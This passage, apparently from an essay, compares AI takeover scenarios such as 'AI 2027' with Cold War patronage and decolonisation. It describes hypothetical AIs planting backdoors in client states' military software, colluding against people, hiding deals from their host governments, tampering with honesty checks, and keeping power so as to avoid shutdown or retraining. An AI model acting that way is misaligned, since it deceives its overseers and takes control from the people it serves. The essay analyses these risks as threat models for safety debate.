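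Washington responds with a better offer, much as it did when Khrushchev courted Burma. It sets aside 15 per cent of American AI computing power for countries that let inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. Many governments accept. More than a dozen, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, refuse because they would still depend on the United States, and begin using Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 helps them with cyberdefence and policing, but it also hides backdoors in their military software that would let it take control.

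Soviet weapons carried less of this danger. A Kalashnikov fired the same way whatever Soviet leaders intended, and Cabral could reject his advisers' battle plans and keep the guns. If an AI designed or ran a defence system, the supplier might be able to disable the system or turn it against its users. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2025 discussion, added that the suppliers could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor versions of them.

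People might ask a friendly AI for tools to check its honesty. Thane Ruthenis answered that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would tamper with those tools too, so people could not verify or enforce a deal with it. His argument assumes that people would have no independent means of checking. Buterin wants to develop such means early, with open-source technology, locally controlled security systems and personal AIs loyal to their users. Kokotajlo objects that in *AI 2027* nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

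Aid would be easier to deliver than it was to Ho Chi Minh or Cabral, because software can cross a border in minutes. Computing power is harder to move, so although Agent-4 can reach every country in the scenario, only governments with large data centres can make much use of it.

### Would the AIs settle with each other instead?

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against people. They later propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor will replace them both. The successor serves the two AIs, though human leaders believe it will serve both countries. This leaves people with no rival to turn to.

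The 2026 scenario ends with a similar bargain. Agent-4 and a Chinese AI offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of space. An aligned American AI accepts and keeps the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 does not tell its host governments about this part of the deal. In later decades a US-led world government replaces China's rulers and other authoritarian regimes, who discover too late that the AIs they trusted had betrayed them. The Americans do better because an AI that shares their aims negotiates for them, though they too give up most of what they might have had.

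These stories illustrate a risk but are not evidence that it will happen. The 2026 scenario's writer tried other endings and ran into problems with them, but admitted that this might reflect only the limits of his imagination.

There are also general arguments for expecting such deals. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* proposes that AIs could combine their goals in a single successor and so no longer need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This undercuts the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs would respect people's property if they used the same laws with one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a simpler objection. Two AIs could promise to respect each other's property without leaving anything for people who posed little threat to either.

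Others doubt that AIs would cooperate so easily. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that an AI may have no explicit list of goals to merge with another's. It compares reading another AI's code to judging a person's intentions from a brain scan. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible because one of them is so much stronger.

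*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, offers a way to think about both kinds of deal. It starts from the idea that war destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful division should suit them better. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Trust is especially hard when one side is quickly growing stronger, because it will soon be able to demand better terms.

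Goldstein applies this to AIs and people of roughly equal power. The same reasoning suggests that two AIs improving at different speeds would struggle to make a lasting deal. But people would also have less reason to believe an AI's promise to protect them, since the AI might soon have no need to keep it. Soviet interest in the ANC faded once Gorbachev wanted better relations with the United States, and an AI's circumstances could change much faster.

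A conflict between AIs would not necessarily help people either. The European powers that had divided Africa went to war with each other in 1914. The winners took Germany's African colonies and ruled them as mandates, and none became independent for decades.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonial powers could withdraw and survive, as France did after losing Algeria and Portugal did after losing its whole African empire. Guerrillas could therefore succeed by making colonial rule too expensive, even when they could not defeat the army. An AI that gave up power might expect people to shut it down or retrain it, which would give it more reason to keep power than a colonial government had. This is not certain, since the two hostile AIs in the 2026 scenario care little about Earth and are content to leave it.

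Colonial governments also needed local people to work in mines and on plantations, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Strikes and desertions hurt these governments, so colonized peoples had some power even without a patron. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans. If he is right, people would lose that power, and a rival AI would have less reason to want them as allies.

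The most important difference favours people, who start in control. Most colonized peoples in 1945 had lost their states decades earlier and had to build armies in exile or in secret. People today run the governments, armies, chip factories and power stations that AI depends on. Even in *AI 2027*, people could probably still "pull the plug" in December 2027, after the AI has begun working against them. Their position is closer to that of Menelik's Ethiopia before the battle of Adwa than to Amílcar Cabral's in 1961, because they can prepare while they still have a functioning state.

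How people should prepare for a dominant AI is less clear. Buterin wants to spread advanced AI widely enough to maintain a balance of power. Kokotajlo agrees that relying on a single dominant AI would be dangerous, but he wants international regulation of the most advanced systems. AI Futures Project expects that having more leading companies would increase the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI, but also the chance that another builds a dangerous one. Competition would also push each company to spend less on safety.
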